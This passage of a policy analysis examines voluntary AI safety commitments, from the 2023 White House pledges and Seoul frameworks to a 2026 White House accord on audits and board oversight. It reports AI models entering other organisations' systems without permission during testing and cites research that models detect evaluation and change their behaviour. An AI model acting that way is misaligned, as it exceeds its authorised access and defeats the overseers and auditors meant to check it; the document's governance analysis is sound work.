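Openness also counts for more than security in the overall scores. Seven of the 30 indicators concern public reporting and three concern model weights, so a company that failed everything on weights would lose only 10 percentage points. The researchers were generous in other ways too. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

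Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the study can't show whether the commitments changed their behaviour. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better, which would be another case of the selection problem.

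OpenAI's first place also depends on what the White House asked for. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), OpenAI earned no points for basic information about its model, such as size and architecture, which the 2023 commitments didn't cover.

### Who kept the Seoul pledge

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul pledge in May 2024, and four joined later. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), each company's main promises were to define the level of risk it considered intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports that companies also promised to publish their frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

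METR has kept a list of the published frameworks, and copies from March and December 2025 show who was late.

| Record | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Only a draft by March 2025 | xAI |
| First framework after March 2025 | NVIDIA |
| Only a related document by December 2025 | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

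Half of the 20 signatories had a framework within about a month of the deadline, and 12 had one by the end of the year. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed, so those weren't a result of the pledge. Seven other companies had one by March 2025, which suggests that a public deadline had some effect. It had less effect on xAI. In May 2025, *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) reported that the company had missed its own deadline for replacing its draft with a final version.

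The promise also covered more than publishing a framework on time. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the original sixteen signatories that February and found that most had not met every part of the promise, including Meta, which had a framework. METR compared the twelve frameworks and found that only eight stated conditions for halting a model's development, although every signatory had promised not to develop a model whose risks it couldn't control.

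### Grades from December 2025 to July 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, regularly has experts grade AI companies on safety. The grades cover more than the Seoul pledge, but they can be compared over time. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other companies a D or D-. Even Anthropic, which earned an A- for sharing information, got only a D for its preparations against existential danger.

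The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) appeared the following July. Anthropic kept its C+, Google DeepMind kept its C, and OpenAI slipped to a C. xAI and DeepSeek fell from a D to a failing grade. Mistral, which the December edition had not graded, came last.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but these moves may reflect only small changes in score. In December, only 0.15 points separated fourth place from seventh, while Anthropic was 1.5 points ahead of fourth. Grades can also change because the reviewers or their criteria change.

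More specifically, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute has campaigned for a pause, so it was likely to judge such changes harshly. But Anthropic confirms its own change in its change log.

### The Frontier Model Forum

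For companies to keep making joint pledges, someone has to turn those pledges into standards. The obvious candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice, partly to help companies keep their voluntary commitments. The reports are only advice, so members can ignore them without breaking any rule.

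Forum members took the top six places in the study of the White House commitments, averaging 74 per cent against 41 for the other ten companies. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because companies could earn a point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, and most of those that earned it were Forum members. But that point is worth only 3.3 percentage points, far less than the gap. The Forum may have helped its members, or it may consist of large developers that were already doing more of what the White House wanted.

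Timber companies in the Forest Stewardship Council need votes from environmental or social groups to change its principles, whereas AI developers in the Forum need only each other's agreement to set a standard.

Members of a developers' association understand the technology, and they may discuss a dangerous flaw more openly without customers or campaigners present. Including outsiders can also slow the work, as happened on the European committee for AI standards. But these are better reasons for sharing information privately than for letting developers alone decide how much safety is enough.

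### The White House accord of September 2026

The accord followed several security incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing. Anthropic then reported four cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed a similar incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Some members of Congress proposed mandatory safeguards. House Speaker Mike Johnson called for voluntary commitments instead, according to *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* in Alaska Native News.

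The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page text with Trump. Microsoft sent representatives to the White House meeting and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended, but neither company signed. The signatories agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems
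- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs

The controls must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The last item closely matches the summer's incidents, which supports the claim that outside pressure tightens at least the wording of voluntary standards.

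It is less clear that the industry was trying to head off a law, as the pre-emption model predicts. Several of the companies had spent September asking for binding federal oversight, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion blog very critical of them. Trump and Johnson seem to have wanted a law less than some of the companies did.

The accord contains no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, as the National Law Review points out. The companies agreed to police themselves, hire outsiders to check, and meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Nothing in the text lets one company inspect another. Trump nevertheless told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", and he called the accord "morally binding", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

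### Deadlines for December and January

The original text had no dates. The government's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on some dates with them. Stan (2026) lists these in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| What each company should have | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A team of its own that monitors safety | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
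| A public plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A first review by an independent board committee (a target only) | 31 January 2027 |

Adding dates makes the accord more prescriptive, and outsiders will at least be able to see whether a company has announced its plan. But some of the commitments are modest. Stan notes that auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company can hire one on 31 December and let the work drag on. Companies need only "aim" to hold the board meeting in time, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

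A new pledge can also give companies more time to do what they have already promised. The 2023 commitments, which no later government withdrew, included red-teaming by outsiders, and all the accord's signatories except xAI had accepted them. The accord does add something, because checking a company's controls is different from attacking its model. But NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already taking or had previously promised some of the accord's steps.

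### Who chooses the auditor and writes the test

Each company chooses its own auditor. The accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories will develop standards at their own meetings, where outsiders have no guaranteed vote. The January deadline is for "internal" standards, so each company can apparently set its own minimum.

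Companies also don't have to publish the auditors' reports. The National Law Review warns that the public may therefore have to rely on a company's own statement that it passed. The text also doesn't specify what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem.

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord but objects that these gaps would let two developers both comply through audits of very different quality. An auditor might have helped to design the controls it is checking, or might agree to leave major risks out of the audit. Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out. That is a reason for caution about her remedies, but the problem is plain from the accord's text, and commentators who don't sell audits have noticed it too.

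A narrow audit can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose a developer has 20 safety controls and asks its auditor to test the 10 it trusts most. Nine of them work, so the company announces that 90 per cent of the tested controls passed. If only 4 of the other 10 work, the pass rate for all 20 is 65 per cent. Readers can't tell that the announced result is flattering unless they know what the audit left out.

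Companies may also prefer a lenient auditor, as forest managers did in Isman's study. The forestry scheme can at least have such an auditor suspended, but nobody has that power under the accord.

AI models are also harder to inspect than factories or forests. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and that giving inspectors full access to the weights and training logs doesn't solve this. An auditor can still check whether a company keeps logs, investigates alarms and limits access to its systems, but will have more trouble confirming that the model is safe.

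### Two readings of the accord

Supporters point out that the signatories have accepted outside audits and board review, which many voluntary programmes lack. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called this a significant positive step by the leaders of every major American lab. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told NEPM that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety.

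The National Law Review gives a more detailed argument for this approach. Banks and other companies already rely on internal controls, independent tests and board oversight. Because the technology changes so quickly, a rule that requires working controls may also stay useful for longer than one that specifies how to build a model. Sending audit results to directors is important because managers have strong financial reasons to release a model even when tests have found unresolved risks.

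Critics doubt that companies will restrain themselves when safety conflicts with profit. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told NEPM that such incidents would have greater consequences as models improved. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thought that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the harm.

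Rost reached a similar conclusion after comparing six ways of governing AI, including the EU's AI Act and American regulation of medical devices. He considers voluntary commitments by AI laboratories the weakest design of the six. But he made all the ratings himself and warns that his sample can't separate the effect of weak institutions from the difficulty of overseeing very capable systems.

The supporters are right that outside audits are better than none, but the critics have the stronger case on enforcement because the accord leaves almost every decision about the audits to the companies. The accord could still become stricter if customers, insurers or the government began to demand the reports, though it doesn't require them to.

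### Proposals for stronger rules

Some proposals would improve voluntary pledges without replacing them. Wang and colleagues want each commitment to specify its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. A promise to "advance AI safety research" would fail this test, because almost any research would satisfy it. Wang and colleagues also want commitments to fit each company's business, since several signatories in 2023 promised to protect model weights although they largely didn't develop models. Companies could then publish a report six months after signing.

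Another proposal is to have outsiders check whether a company follows its own framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for such reviews, which Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission. The reviews would show whether a company follows its rules, but not whether those rules are too weak. The chemical industry's outside certification seems to have had the same limitation.

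The accord could also become law. Its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps", and the National Law Review suggests that Congress could require the audits while regulators set minimum standards for independence, testing and reporting. The White House's AI task force adopted a charter on 15 October and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on AI risk, including how to control models and hold developers accountable (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). The task force itself has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026), so its findings should appear in early 2027.

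Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to go much further than the accord by putting the final decision outside the company. In a November 2026 essay, he proposed a law that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training, and developers would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He opposes a general pause.

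### Would such rules entrench the leading companies?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules intended to restrain them. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has also described the labs' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors, according to AI Central. Ferguson is now a vice chair of the task force that deals with the signatories.

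The charge rests partly on the fixed cost of compliance. Suppose a rule required audits and a safety team that cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million. The large company might welcome the rule even if the rule did nothing for safety.

AI Central applies this argument to the accord. It says that the signatories promised only what they already did, and that a later law based on the accord would make those practices a legal requirement that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. The worry about a later law is reasonable, since the companies would have written its first draft. But it is doubtful that all six already did everything in the accord. xAI had just received a failing grade for safety, and the companies have since agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors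 by the end of December, which suggests that some of them didn't already have both.

Amodei's plan is also a strange way to protect a leading company, because the waiting period and the power to block training would fall first on whichever company had the most powerful model, and Anthropic is among the leaders. The testing requirements could still burden smaller developers more heavily, but lawmakers could limit this by exempting them, much as California's law reserves its main duties for large developers. A rule can benefit both the public and the companies that lobbied for it, so a company's motive for supporting a rule doesn't determine whether the rule would make AI safer.

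### How the accord compares with older programmes

The accord resembles some voluntary programmes that held companies to strict standards, but also some that achieved little.

| Programme | Who sets the rules | Who inspects | What a violator risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Accord, before the handover | Clothing brands and unions, with half the votes each | Independent inspectors | Loss of most customers |
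| Nuclear operators' institute | The operators | The institute | Action by the federal regulator |
| Responsible Care, from 2005 | The chemical companies' association | Outside auditors | Very little |
| White House accord | The signatories | An auditor each company hires | No penalty under the accord |

Like the nuclear operators, the AI companies are few and may all suffer if one has a serious accident. A senior executive of each company has signed in person, and government officials are watching. But nuclear operators competed much less, and a regulator backed their institute. AI companies are racing to release better models, so each has more to gain by doing less than it promised.

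The accord's rules and penalties most closely resemble those of Responsible Care. Like that programme, the accord may do more to prevent accidents than slower or less visible harms, because an AI model that breaks into a hospital's computers would embarrass the whole industry. The government could also provide the threat that the accord lacks. According to AI Central, the Federal Trade Commission is already investigating, separately from the accord, how OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies disclose and contain such incidents.

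By 6 December 2026, none of the accord's deadlines had passed, so its record is too short to judge. The companies could meet every deadline before any auditor has finished a report.
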